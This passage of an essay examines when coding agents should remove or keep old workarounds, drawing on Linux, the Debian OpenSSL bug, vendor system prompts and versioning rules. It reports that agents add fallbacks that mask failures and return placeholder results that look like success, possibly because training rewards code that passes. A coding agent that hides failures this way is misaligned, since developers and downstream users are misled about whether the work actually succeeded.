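His reasons are practical. If upgrades are safe, people install them instead of staying on old kernels with known security holes. He also remembers that when developers worked without the rule, they would fix suspend and resume on one machine and break it on another, and the kernel as a whole never became reliable.

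The rule lets developers change anything in the kernel as long as nobody's existing use breaks, and they make exceptions for serious security holes, for hardware found only in museums, and for some regressions that affect very few people. Keeping old programs working sometimes means leaving something odd in place. For example, one file that the kernel uses to report on a running program has fields that always contain zero, because the kernel no longer has the numbers or because showing them had leaked information. Programs that read the file expect those fields, so the zeros stay. An agent tidying this code could easily mistake them for unneeded leftovers.

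The kernel's rule is looser than Chesterton's in that developers don't have to know why a behaviour exists before changing it. In 2023 Torvalds advised fixing a bug cleanly, knowing that a complaint might force a revert. If developers know a change is risky, the guidance is to search other projects' code for anything that might break and ask the people likely to be affected. If the risk then looks small, they may go ahead, but must state the risk in the patch description.

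This approach works because people test the kernel's pre-release versions and somebody is always available to revert a bad change. Thorsten Leemhuis, an unpaid volunteer, tracks the reports. Developers still often questioned or ignored the documentation's neutral explanations of the rule, so in February 2026 Leemhuis proposed adding more of Torvalds's statements to it. A small library with only one maintainer has few testers and nobody tracking complaints, so more checking has to happen before an agent's clean-up.

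### Who gains and who loses

The general argument for caution starts with the fact that whoever removes a workaround sees the benefit immediately. The developer of the booking site gets a shorter `parseDay` within minutes, and judging by the repository alone, the change is an improvement.

The loss falls on people the developer doesn't know. The guest in New York who sees the wrong date had no part in the decision and can't read the code. He may blame himself, or book elsewhere without reporting the problem. The developer therefore knows what he gained but has almost no information about the harm.

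The loss also appears late, when it may be hard to undo. Kernel developers can often revert a change if somebody reports the problem before the release. A few weeks after the release, other software may depend on the new behaviour, and reverting the change would break that software. In 2024 Torvalds refused to treat a fault from an almost ten-year-old patch as a regression, arguing that a fault nobody had found for so long couldn't be critical. Even under the kernel's rule, a downstream user who notices too late can lose the claim to have the old behaviour restored.

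The delay does more harm when an agent makes the changes, because it can make many before the first complaint arrives. Suppose an agent wrongly removes one needed workaround a week across a company's projects. If the first complaint takes four months, roughly as long as the kernel's 2013 version guard lasted before Noonan's report, the agent will have removed about 17 by then. The weekly rate is invented, but the total grows in proportion to both the rate and the delay. A person would probably be more careful after causing the first failure, but an agent that starts each task afresh will repeat the mistake unless somebody records the lesson where the agent will read it.

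Brief's post adds that removing code used to be slow because a developer had to find it and work out what else it affected, which left time for doubts. Agents have made deletion nearly effortless, but learning why the code exists still means asking colleagues or reading years of old pull requests. Brief offers no measurements for this, and agents may make the reason easier to find as well. But a developer can now accept a finished deletion without understanding the code.

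### What code gains from use

The extreme case is rewriting a whole program. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Oren Eini, a developer who reviews code on a project more than fifteen years old with over a million lines, argues that code still needs to be maintainable even if an agent can regenerate the program whenever somebody wants a new feature. Suppose a developer spends a week correcting an agent's output until the program behaves as it should. Six months later the developer asks for a change, and the agent rewrites everything. The new code may look as good as the old, but it has lost the corrections from that week, which Eini thinks were worth far more than the code.

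The case for keeping old code holds even if an agent wrote it. People have since reviewed it, users have tried it, and it has run under real loads, and somebody would have to repeat all of that checking for the new code. Eini adds that the number of users at which Hyrum's law begins to matter is "surprisingly low". He doesn't think a second agent can do the review, because somebody would still have to specify exactly what the program should do, and a specification would probably omit the reason for an old workaround.

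Eini argues from experience and gives no measurements. His point also supports keeping a working program more strongly than it supports keeping any particular line, because a workaround for a browser that nobody uses can survive years in production as easily as one that thousands of people need. Use shows that the whole program works with the line in it. An agent that deletes the line loses that assurance without knowing whether the line mattered.

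In a list of lessons from 14 years at Google, Addy Osmani objects to treating new features as real work and compatibility as maintenance. He argues that users build on a system's quirks and even its bugs, and so "compatibility is product". On this view, an agent that deletes a compatibility shim during a clean-up has removed a feature. Few developers would let an agent drop a documented feature to make the code neater. Osmani accepts that features are eventually retired, but he wants developers to plan the retirement of an old interface as a migration, with time and tools for the people who have to move.

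### The Debian OpenSSL bug

The classic example of a harmful clean-up happened long before coding agents and involved code that was odd but deliberate, though not a compatibility workaround. OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many programs, has a random number generator that keeps a pool of unpredictable data, from which programs make their secret keys. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, distributes its own copy of the library.

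In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind had flagged OpenSSL for using uninitialised memory, which is memory that a program reads before it has stored anything there. This is normally a bug. OpenSSL's developers had done it on purpose, on the theory that whatever happened to be in the memory might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package for Debian, traced the warnings to two places in one file:

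```c
/* line 247 */
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

/* line 467 */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
#endif
```

Both calls mixed the contents of a buffer (a block of memory) into the pool. The first was in the function that added data to the pool. All the real randomness came in through this line, but some callers passed it a partly filled buffer, which caused the warnings. The second was in the function that returned random bytes, and it mixed in whatever the caller's buffer already contained. This call wasn't needed, and OpenSSL already had a setting, `PURIFY`, that left it out for people using Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind.

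Roeckx asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both lines, and admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). A reply from an OpenSSL address favoured removing them if it helped with debugging (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). Roeckx removed them. His first attempt had no effect because it changed a copy of the file that the build didn't use (Kinkhorst, 2008, *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*). The next version corrected this, and the fault reached users in September 2006.

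After that, only the process ID, the number an operating system gives each running program, varied from one run to the next. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers on each of three families of processor, or 98,301 in all. On a typical PC, a user who created a login key of a given type and size got one of 32,767 keys, so an attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one. The library gave no warning because the function still added to its running estimate of how much randomness it had received.

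The fault lasted almost 20 months. Debian disclosed it on 13 May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), which credited Luciano Bello with the discovery. Bello had apparently needed many prime numbers and noticed that some repeated. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), Ryan Finnie recalls that he came across the fault nearly a year before the announcement but didn't report it.

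Ordinary tests would not have helped much. In *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), the programmer Russ Cox pointed out that the output of any single run still looked perfectly random, but two people had a good chance of getting the same output. He couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught this.

Restoring the line didn't repair the keys people had already made. Users had to find and replace them in dozens of programs, and administrators who had never run Debian had to check whether anyone had given their servers a weak key. Finnie says attackers were still exploiting the fault in 2024.

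Cox called the use of uninitialised memory, which caused the warnings, mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking". Roeckx was right that OpenSSL could do without it. But the line that used this memory also did something essential, as the slashes in `parseDay` do.

Roeckx asked before he removed anything, but he got permission without anyone explaining what the first line was for. Chesterton's rule would have required him to state the line's use, and trying to do so would probably have led him or the OpenSSL developers to notice that the two calls were in different functions. Cox believes that showing a developer the file before and after the change would likely have exposed the mistake. An agent can go wrong in the same way if it asks a busy developer "can I remove this?" and treats a yes as an explanation.

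### Removal after an inquiry

Under Chesterton's rule, an agent can remove old code once it has found the reason for it and shown that the reason no longer applies. This answers the objection that an agent that never removes anything is useless, since old code costs money to maintain and a developer who asks for a clean-up wants some of it gone. Even Brief's post, which argues for the rule, accepts that most fences are obsolete and need to be cleared.

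Following the rule often takes almost no extra work. The agent working on `parseDay` could add the check for empty text, leave the slashes, and mention that they look redundant but that it doesn't know why they are there. The developer would get everything he asked for, and he could explain the slashes or ignore the note.

When the task is to remove the code, the agent has to look for the reason it exists. This view is hardest to defend when that search fails. Under a strict reading of Chesterton's rule, the line would then stay forever, because nobody can state its use. Brief's post describes a lost reason as a debt that has come due, since the owner must either keep something he doesn't understand or remove it and find out what happens.

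An agent that cannot find the reason for a line of code can follow the kernel's procedure for risky changes. The agent can report what it searched and who might depend on the line, and leave the decision to a person who can warn those users and restore the code if they complain. This drops Chesterton's requirement of a stated reason, but the person making the change still has to look for downstream users first and repair any damage afterwards.

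## The case that agents keep too much old code

Some developers complain that coding agents treat every line as deliberate and go on supporting code that nobody needs. The blog post *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* describes a typical case, in which a developer adds a feature one day and starts replacing it the next. The agent writes the replacement but also adds a legacy fallback, a second path that keeps the day-old version working.

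According to the post, agents keep too much old code because they obey Chesterton's fence but have no memory of earlier tasks, so they rarely know why anything is there. A developer remembers that yesterday's code was an experiment, but an agent may treat it as cautiously as code that has run for ten years. Such an agent follows only half of Chesterton's rule, because it leaves the fence standing without finding out what the fence is for.

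### How a needless fallback grows

Suppose the developer of the booking site starts a new bookings page and stores the guest's day of arrival in a field called `date`. The next day, before anybody has used the page, he asks an agent to rename the field `checkIn`. The agent does so, but writes the line that reads the field like this:

```js
const arrival = booking.checkIn ?? booking.date;
```

The `??` operator uses the value on its right when the one on its left is missing. No saved booking has a `date`, so the second half of the line does nothing. A week later the developer asks for a check that rejects bookings with no day of arrival. The agent reads the line above, concludes that older bookings use `date`, and lets them through:

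```js
if (!booking.checkIn && !booking.date) {
  throw new Error("No day of arrival");
}
```

It also writes a test in which a booking with only a `date` passes the check. The next agent to work on the page finds that the fallback, the check and the test are consistent, and has good reason to think the project promised to support the old field.

Then the developer asks for a new field called `date`, for the day the guest paid. The agent may avoid the name to protect old bookings that don't exist. If it uses the name and a fault in the booking form leaves `checkIn` empty, the booking no longer causes an error. It passes the check because it has a payment date, and the site reserves a room for that date.

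Nobody decided to support an old format, and each edit after the first was reasonable given the code the agent found. *Chesterton's Thicket* calls the result of many such edits a thicket of fences, each of which a developer has to investigate to learn whether it matters. Large organisations have long had the same problem because their staff change, but the post argues, without giving measurements, that people could never create it as quickly as agents do.

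### Fallbacks that hide failures

Sean Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, objects to fallbacks in new code as well. He had used Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic, which calls for something like the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. He writes that an agent given such a task will usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first one fails. A developer looking at the finished groups may not know which method produced them.

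Goedecke also says an agent may return a fixed answer when a call to an AI model fails, or fill in placeholder data when another company's service doesn't supply the real data. He considers these fallbacks a small nuisance in production code, because a developer can remove them before submitting a pull request. They do more damage in prototypes, where a developer judges an idea by the results without reading every line. If a fallback produced those results, the developer has learned nothing about the idea.

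A fallback that passes review can also harm downstream users, who may mistake placeholder data for real data. Because the program reports no error, nobody investigates. This weakens the assumption that it is safer for an agent to add or keep an extra code path.

Goedecke's best guess is that reinforcement learning causes the habit, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training. This is conjecture, as is the similar explanation for deleted workarounds. Goedecke also considers whether vendors ask for fallbacks in their hidden instructions, but at least one vendor has told its agent to avoid them.

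### Code that nobody had a reason to write

A third complaint is that developers can no longer assume a piece of code was added in response to a real problem. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* discusses a function that reads one value from Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. If the connection fails, the function waits a twentieth of a second and tries again, doubling the wait each time, and gives up after five attempts. An LLM wrote these retries, which the post describes as over-engineering, but an experienced developer might assume that somebody added them after an outage.

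A retry loop used to be evidence that somebody had needed it, because a person has to take some trouble to write one. An agent can write one in seconds whether or not there has ever been an outage, so the loop is now much weaker evidence. This is a serious objection to applying Chesterton's fence to machine-written code.

But people can come to need code that nobody had a good reason to write. The four waits in the Redis function add up to three quarters of a second. Suppose the database restarts every night and takes half a second to come back. The retries last longer than the restart, so nobody notices it. If a developer deletes them as machine-written clutter, the site will show errors every night. Hyrum's law applies to this code too, because users depend on what the code does and don't know who wrote it.

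The age of the code and whether anybody has used it are therefore better guides to whether it is safe to delete than who wrote it. The `date` fallback was safe to delete on the day the agent wrote it, because the page had no users and no saved data. The Redis retries might also have been safe to delete on their first day, but after a year in production a developer would have to check before removing them.

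*Chesterton's Fence is no more* proposes instead that teams treat any behaviour without a test as unnecessary and let agents remove it. This could work in a new project where everyone knows the rule from the start. In an older project, the people who left out a test didn't know that they were giving permission to delete the code, and the slashes in `parseDay` would be among the first things removed.

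### What Anthropic told Claude Code

Vendors try to control both faults through the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request. *Claude Code System Prompt* is a third-party copy of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code, captured on 9 December 2025 from a session with the Sonnet 4.5 model. Anthropic told the agent not to add fallbacks for situations that can't happen, and not to use feature flags (switches that turn a new behaviour on or off) or "backwards-compatibility shims when you can just change the code". It also told the agent to completely delete anything unused.

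The same list limited the agent to changes the user had requested or that were clearly necessary, and stated that a bug fix "doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up". This rule protects odd code as long as the agent is working on something else. An agent that followed it while adding the check for empty text to `parseDay` would have left the slashes alone.

When the task itself changes an interface, the shim instruction pushes the agent towards removing old code. Suppose the developer asks the agent to rename `parseDay` to `parseDate`. The agent could keep a compatibility shim, a small function under the old name that calls the new one. Under Anthropic's instruction, it instead changes every call to the new name and removes the old one. This is better inside the booking site, because the agent can find and edit every caller and the developer has one less function to maintain.

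If the developer also publishes `parseDay` in a package, other companies' programs may call it too, and the agent can't edit those programs. They will break when the companies install the next version. The instruction is therefore safe only if the agent takes "the code" to include every caller. On that reading, it would have allowed glibc's `memcpy` shim, because glibc's developers couldn't edit Flash. But an agent might take "the code" to mean the function it is working on, which it can always change, and then it would never write a shim.

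The order to delete unused code has the same weakness. An agent can search a repository and establish that nothing in it calls a function, but an important part of a library's interface can look unused because only programs outside the repository call it. Anthropic's list also counted re-exporting types as a hack. When a developer moves a type (a description of what a piece of data contains) to another file, a re-export lets other code keep importing it from the old location. An agent working on an application can update those imports and leave out the re-export, but leaving it out of a library may break downstream users' programs.

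These instructions were fairly new in December. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a third-party comparison from that September, shows that Anthropic cut the list where the instructions later appeared from five items to one, which was about planning tasks. Anthropic also removed advice to look at the surrounding code before making an edit. That advice might have helped an agent recognise a workaround.

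Some users thought the newer instructions went too far. roman01la (2026), in *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, counted 15 to 20 instructions in Claude Code's prompts to do minimal work and only three or four to be thorough, and blamed this imbalance for the agent's cutting corners. The patch rewrites the prompts to correct it. A count of instructions doesn't show how much each one affects the agent, but telling an agent to do less can also lead it to investigate less.

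### Whether the shim instruction survives

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who write their own prompts, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. It offers a sample prompt to prevent this. Much of the sample's wording matches the captured Claude Code prompt, including the rules about scope and fallbacks, but it omits two rules: the sentence on shims, which comes right after the fallback rules in the Claude Code prompt, and the order to delete unused code. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The guide's readers may be building agents for libraries with many outside callers, which would be a good reason to omit both rules, but this is a guess.

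Another sample prompt in the guide tells an agent to ask the user before doing anything hard to reverse, such as deleting a file, but lets it edit files without asking because it classes edits as local and reversible. This makes sense for the repository, where a developer can restore a deleted line in seconds, but after a release the developer can't undo the effects on downstream users.

The instruction lasted longer in Claude Code itself. CodeDocs Vault, a set of third-party notes on the program, quotes the shim sentence in full. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a third-party collection of text extracted from the program, covers the version of 22 June 2026. It includes a passage that Piebald summarises as an order to delete unused code completely rather than add compatibility shims. But Claude Code assembles its prompt from more than 500 such pieces and uses many of them only under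 certain conditions, so a passage can be in the program without reaching every model.

A month later, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reported a much larger change in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It had found that its rules often conflicted with each other and with users' requests, and that newer models could rely on judgement and the surrounding code. Shihipar doesn't list the removed rules, so it isn't clear whether these models still receive the shim instruction.

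Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after the cut, but Shihipar doesn't describe the evaluations. If they only check whether an agent's code passes tests, they would miss most of the errors discussed here, because code can pass even if the agent kept a needless fallback or removed an untested workaround.

Shihipar does describe a change to the instructions on comments. Anthropic used to tell Claude Code to write no comments by default, and to keep any it did write to one short line. An agent following that rule could add a necessary workaround without explaining it, leaving the next agent unable to tell it from an unnecessary one. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude Code to match the surrounding code in naming, idiom and number of comments. This should lead the agent to explain its workarounds in a project that already does so, but it may also lead the agent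 to add another fallback to a file full of unexplained ones.

### OpenAI's instructions

OpenAI publishes sample prompts for its coding models. The one in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes instructions to avoid "success-shaped fallbacks", which make a failure look like a success, and to report errors openly. These instructions are almost exactly what Goedecke wanted.

OpenAI's advice on old behaviour was nearly the opposite of the captured Claude Code prompt's. It told the agent to preserve intended behaviour, put deliberate changes behind a flag, and add tests when behaviour changes. Anthropic's prompt discouraged flags wherever the agent could simply change the code. OpenAI's approach gives downstream users more protection, but it produces more of the double paths that *Chesterton's Thicket* criticises. It also covers only intended behaviour, so it would not protect the payroll program that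 relied on the date library's mistake of giving June 31 days.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* closes much of this gap. Its sample prompt tells an agent to preserve the behaviour that callers rely on when consolidating or removing code, unless the task requires a change. This includes accidental behaviour, so the prompt comes much closer to accounting for Hyrum's law. But the agent has to know what the callers rely on, and it may not be able to see the callers. OpenAI advises developers to describe such behaviour in the prompt, but this doesn't help a developer who has forgotten why `parseDay` uses slashes.

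OpenAI recommended shorter prompts before Anthropic did. Its September 2025 guidance for GPT-5-Codex gave "less is more" as the main principle, because training had already built in many good practices and too much prompting could make the results worse (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's later prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex still runs to several pages. If vendors do move these rules from prompts into training, outsiders will find it harder to learn what an agent does with old code, because they can't read a trained preference the way they can read a prompt.

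### How one agent makes both errors

The complaint that agents keep too much would contradict the fear of removal only if agents leaned consistently one way. An agent that can't tell needed code from needless code will make both errors, and a general instruction to delete more or less will only exchange one for the other. Suppose a project contains 100 odd pieces of code, of which 20 are needed. If the agent can't tell which, its deletions will on average fall evenly on both kinds:

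| Share of odd code the agent deletes | Needed pieces lost | Needless pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 72 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 |

Now suppose the agent can correctly identify half of the needed pieces and half of the needless ones, and still deletes half of the rest at random. It loses five needed pieces and keeps 20 needless ones, half as many of each as in the middle row. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better information can reduce both errors at once, which a stricter rule can't do.

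A single edit can show both tendencies. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line fault with a 60-line edit that removed existing code and added needless precautions.

There is stronger evidence that agents add too much code than that they keep too much old code. Anthropic acknowledges that two of its models overengineer, and Goel and colleagues measured unneeded code in agents' patches, although developers' patches contained it too. The evidence about old code comes mostly from developers who describe their own work but give no counts.

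Agents may also misjudge which old code to keep because of how it looks. The line that reads `checkIn` and then `date` looks like typical support for an older format, so an agent is likely to think that somebody needs it. The slashes in `parseDay` have no obvious purpose, so they look like clutter. An agent that judges by appearance would make the wrong decision in both cases, keeping the first and deleting the second.

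The developer could have prevented the first mistake by telling the agent that no saved booking used `date`. Shihipar recommends using most of CLAUDE.md, a project's instruction file for Claude Code, to describe the project's hidden traps. A note there that the bookings page has no users yet would let an agent delete old formats freely, but somebody would have to remove the note when the page goes live.

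## The case that only documented behaviour must be kept

An agent can rarely see who uses a program, but it can often read what the project has promised its users. Some developers think a project owes users only the behaviour it documents, and that an agent may therefore change any other behaviour without finding out why it exists. Fedora's glibc maintainer took this position when he told users to take the Flash problem to Adobe. This view is close to the opposite of the Linux kernel's rule against regressions.

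This view has practical appeal because it lets maintainers improve undocumented behaviour freely, while users who rely only on what is documented can upgrade without worrying that their code will break. A coding agent also doesn't have to guess which undocumented behaviour people depend on.

### Two written promises

*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a set of rules for numbering releases, applies this view to version numbers such as 2.4.1. A project must first declare its public API, the part of the software it offers to other programs. An incompatible change to the public API raises the first number, a compatible addition raises the second, and a compatible bug fix raises the third. The rules define a bug fix as an internal change that corrects wrong behaviour, and the definition doesn't depend on whether anyone relies on that behaviour.

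Suppose the date library that gives June 31 days documents its function as returning the number of days in a month. An agent corrects the answer to 30 and raises the version from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. The payroll program accepts any version from 2.4.1 up to but not including 3.0.0, the kind of range SemVer recommends as safe, so it picks up the fix with its next update. It still subtracts a day to correct for the old error, and starts paying people for 29 days. The payroll programmer had no reason to check the update, because its version number marked it as a backward-compatible fix.

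SemVer leaves some room for judgement. If a project has accidentally broken its public API and correcting the mistake would harm a huge number of users, SemVer suggests releasing the correction as a new major version, even though the rules would allow a patch.

Go's developers published a fuller promise with version 1 of the programming language in 2012. They intend programs written to the Go 1 specification to keep compiling and running correctly without changes for as long as the specification lasts. But a program may break if it depends on behaviour that the specification leaves undefined, or on a bug that violates the specification. Security fixes may break programs too. The developers also guarantee nothing about speed, so the promise wouldn't have covered Bosman's program, which slowed down when glibc began copying backwards.

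But the list of exceptions ends with a commitment to avoid harming existing code "whenever feasible", even in these cases. An agent that read only the clause on bugs would miss this commitment and treat the clause as permission to fix any bug without further thought.

The notes for Go 1.3 describe the fix for a bug in Cgo, the tool that connects Go programs to C code, that confused different C types. Some programmers relied on the bug to refer to a type by either of two names, and Go's developers made this officially legal when they fixed the bug. Others relied on it to pass C types from one package to another. The developers ruled that this had never been legal and let those programs break. According to DevClass, Russ Cox, then Go's technical lead, later promised that no Go 2 would break Go 1 programs, and a further Go proposal aimed to keep older programs running the same way even when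 they depend on a bug that a newer version fixes.

### Regenerating code to keep it unpredictable

Users come to rely on behaviour even when the contract doesn't promise it, as Hyrum's law predicts. *Intentional instability* (2025) therefore proposes changing such behaviour on purpose. Because AI can easily write a new implementation, a project could repeatedly regenerate its code from the same specification and tell the AI to vary everything the specification leaves open, so that users could rely only on the contract.

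The post's example is a function called `get_markers`, which lists the markers in a file. If a marker occurs twice, the function raises an error, and the specification requires the error message to name every repeated marker. It doesn't fix the wording, so the AI has to choose one. Once the function is released, somebody will write a program that reads the message. Here is one way to do it in Python:

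```python
names = str(error).split(": ")[1].split(", ")
```

This takes the text after the first colon and splits it at the commas. The post gives three messages that all satisfy the specification, and the line of Python does very different things with them:

| Error message | Names the program finds |
|---|---|
| The following markers are repeated: foo, bar | "foo" and "bar" |
| src/input.py: Repeated markers: foo (lines 506, 912); bar (lines 321, 700) | "Repeated markers" |
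| foo, bar: Markers repeated. | "Markers repeated." |

If the maintainers regenerate the function and the message changes from the first form to the third, the user complains. The maintainers learn that people need the names in machine-readable form, so they add a documented field for them, `repeated_markers`, and can keep changing the wording of the message.

The plan assumes that the user notices, but in this example the program doesn't crash. It reports a marker called "Markers repeated.", and it may be some time before anyone investigates. The wording changes only when the project releases a regenerated version, so a user could write a program, test it and depend on it for months before the next release breaks it. Each regeneration also replaces code that has been checked through use with code that hasn't, which was Eini's objection to rewriting programs for every new feature.

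The post concedes that changing every unspecified detail is "very hostile", since users often have good reasons for depending on those details. One much milder use it recommends is to generate several versions of the code and test customers' programs against all of them, which exposes wrong assumptions before they do harm.

### Map order and GREASE

In the programming language Go, a map stores values under keys, as a phone book stores numbers under names, and a program can loop over all its entries. Before version 1, the order of the entries was unspecified but differed between kinds of hardware, so a test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. Version 1, released in 2012, defined the order as unpredictable, even for two loops over the same map. According to the release notes, code that depends on the order will now "break early", while it is still easy to fix. Another reason,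 given by a Go developer, is that the team can later replace the map's implementation without breaking people's incorrect code.

Go 1.0 started each loop over a map at a random place, but the new implementation in Go 1.1 stopped doing so for maps with eight or fewer entries. ianlancetaylor (2013), in *runtime*, proposed restoring the random start because people kept reporting tests that worked with the main Go compiler and failed with gccgo, another Go compiler. davecheney objected that this was "going out of our way to prove a point" and might slow maps down. adg replied that the original randomization had exposed a lot of poorly written tests. rogpeppe said he had almost submitted a test that relied on the order, even though colleagues had reviewed it. Go 1.3 restored the variation and broke programs that had come to depend on the order of small maps.

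Programmers can also rely on the randomness itself, for example by taking the first entry the loop produces when they want a random one. But the fix yields at most eight different orders, and randall77 warned in the same discussion that anyone who really wants randomness has to produce it themselves.

GREASE applies a related technique to network software. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, begins with a message in which the browser lists the features it supports. The server must ignore any it doesn't recognise, so that browsers can add new ones. A faulty server might reject the connection instead, and nobody would notice until a new feature appeared, by which time there could be many such servers. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of meaningless values, such as the hexadecimal number `0x0A0A`,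 for browsers to include at random. A faulty server fails as soon as it receives one, while its developers can still fix it easily.

Go's loops vary behaviour that the contract leaves open, while GREASE checks that servers obey a rule already in the contract. Go can change the order on every loop, which is likely to expose a mistake on the day somebody makes it. For GREASE, Benjamin suggests that a browser might keep its choices fixed for a whole release, because an intermittent failure can disappear when the browser automatically retries. He also advises browsers not to retry with GREASE switched off, since that would let faulty servers go on working. Regenerated code would also change about once per release, but it would lack the specification that GREASE relies on, which already states exactly what a correct server must do.

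### What contracts leave out

The most common objection to this view is that no contract covers everything users reasonably need. In *Is backward compatibility even possible?*, Bobbie describes an invented budgeting app with problems based on real ones. The developer makes the yearly tax summary almost instant, and a partner's website breaks because its code depended on the calculation taking at least five seconds. A new log message fills users' disks. Hardly anyone would think to promise a minimum delay or a maximum amount of logging. Abseil, Google's C++ library, has a written compatibility policy, but its developers accept that at scale any change may break some user.

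A defender can answer that a project should extend its contract when its developers learn that an undocumented behaviour matters to users. For example, JUnit, a tool for running tests of Java programs, hadn't specified the order in which tests ran, but users had come to depend on it. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* says that when a Java update changed the order, JUnit's developers specified one that matched the old order rather than asking all their users to repair their tests.

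This answer works for a project that has a contract and whose maintainers hear from users, but much of the code that agents edit has no contract. Nobody documented `parseDay`, for example, so if only documented behaviour must be kept, the agent could make it return anything. SemVer holds that documenting a public API is a professional duty, but that doesn't help an agent when the code's author neglected it. The agent does better to treat a missing contract as a gap in its knowledge than as permission to change behaviour.

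### Who bears the cost

Many people who rely on undocumented behaviour did nothing unusual, so breaking their software may be less fair than it seems. The Fedora users who heard distorted music had never called `memcpy`. Programmers who depend on unspecified order mostly do so by accident. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* describes how hard it was for Google to update Java when thousands of places in its code might have relied on the order of hash tables, Java's equivalent of Go's maps. In a typical case, a programmer wrote a test that expected three elements in the order they happened to arrive. The post concludes that the people doing the update couldn't simply break such code, even though it was wrong.

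Deliberate variation can also hurt users who follow the contract. Java's newer immutable maps change their order each time a program starts. Lideström (2023), in *The non-deterministic iteration order of Immutable Collections*, recalls a Java tool that seemed to report problems with different modules on every run. After much confusion, he realised that it was listing the same modules in a different order. In the same discussion, a developer of the search engine Elasticsearch agreed that code shouldn't depend on the order, but said that when his team's code did so by mistake, they couldn't reproduce the bug. Stephen Colebourne, quoted by Bourrillion (2025) in *StableValue and non-deterministic iteration order*, called the main way of creating these maps "a bit of a hand grenade" and had more or less banned it at a previous company.

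Developers can reduce these costs by varying behaviour only in tests. Google gave Java's hash tables a new random order in every test run but a fixed one in production, according to a Google engineer quoted by Marks (2016) in *RFR(m): 8139233 add initial compact immutable collection implementations*. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, shuffles lists before certain sorts to expose code that relies on the order of equal items, but only in a special build for expensive checks (*Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM*, 2026). In *StableValue and non-deterministic iteration order*, Ernst (2025) asked for a way to set the seed, the number that determines the order, so that a failed test could be rerun with the same order. Varying behaviour only in tests seems the best approach for regenerated code too. A company could test its own programs against ten versions of `get_markers` and release only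 one.

Keeping old behaviour also harms people, which is a better argument for this position than blaming users. Stuart Feldman, who created the build tool Make, realised within weeks that requiring a tab at the start of certain lines was a bad idea. He kept the rule because a dozen friends were already using the program. In a remark that Bobbie quotes, he later said that he "wrought havoc on tens of millions" instead. The tab rule was an explicit part of Make, so a policy of keeping only documented behaviour would have protected it, but the same trade-off applies to undocumented behaviour.

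### Variation that starts too late

Deliberate variation prevents dependence only if it starts before people depend on the behaviour. After that it is a breaking change, which is why Marks, who works on Java at Oracle, thought it unwise to randomise Java's existing collections by default. Ordinary improvements can also break code that depends on the old behaviour. OpenJDK's *JEP 180*, a plan for Java 8, announced that the iteration order of hash tables would change within the limits of the specification. The developers of Apache Hive, a data-processing system, found that the new order changed their results in several places. They divided the repairs among contributors, and Apache Hive's *HIVE 9033* covers only one part.

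GREASE started early for the values it covers, but shuffling their order came later. Benjamin (2021), in *Add an option to permute ClientHello extension order*, noted that some systems had come to rely on the order of the items in a browser's opening message, although the TLS specification doesn't permit this. Chrome's developers decided to shuffle the items, but acknowledged that the order might already have become fixed in practice, so they planned to introduce the change slowly and watch for breakage. According to Fastly's *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, the change allows about a trillion possible orders, so practically every connection from Chrome would have a different fingerprint under JA3, a method of recognising client software from its opening message.

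Developers can successfully start varying a behaviour that people already rely on if they can reach everyone affected. Google randomised the order of its Java hash tables long after its programmers had come to rely on it, but the affected code was in the company's own repository, so the people making the change could report each failure to the team responsible. glibc's developers couldn't do that for Flash, and an agent that starts varying the behaviour of a ten-year-old public library can't do it for that library's users.

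### What the view protects

This view protects more odd code than it seems to. If a project promises to support a certain browser, it needs its workarounds for that browser to keep the promise, however ugly they are. When it drops the promise, the protection ends. Go 1.3 withdrew support for Windows 2000, partly because of difficulties with how that system handled exceptions, and any code that existed only to cope with them could then go. The results for some of the earlier examples are:

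| Odd code | Relevant promise | May an agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slashes in `parseDay`, if the site supports old versions of Safari | Dates work in the supported browsers | No |
| Empty assembly statement in the kernel | The kernel works with the compilers it supports | Not while one of them needs it |
| Special treatment of SimCity | None, unless Microsoft promised that old games would run | Yes |
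| glibc's old `memcpy` label | The manual rules out overlapping areas | Yes |
| A June of 31 days | The function returns the length of a month | Yes |

If only documented behaviour must be kept, bug-for-bug behaviour gets little protection, because contracts seldom include bugs. Workarounds are safest when they handle problems in something the project has promised to run on, such as a compiler or a browser. Windows' special treatment of SimCity is also a workaround, but it is less protected because SimCity is a program that runs on Windows and broke its rules.

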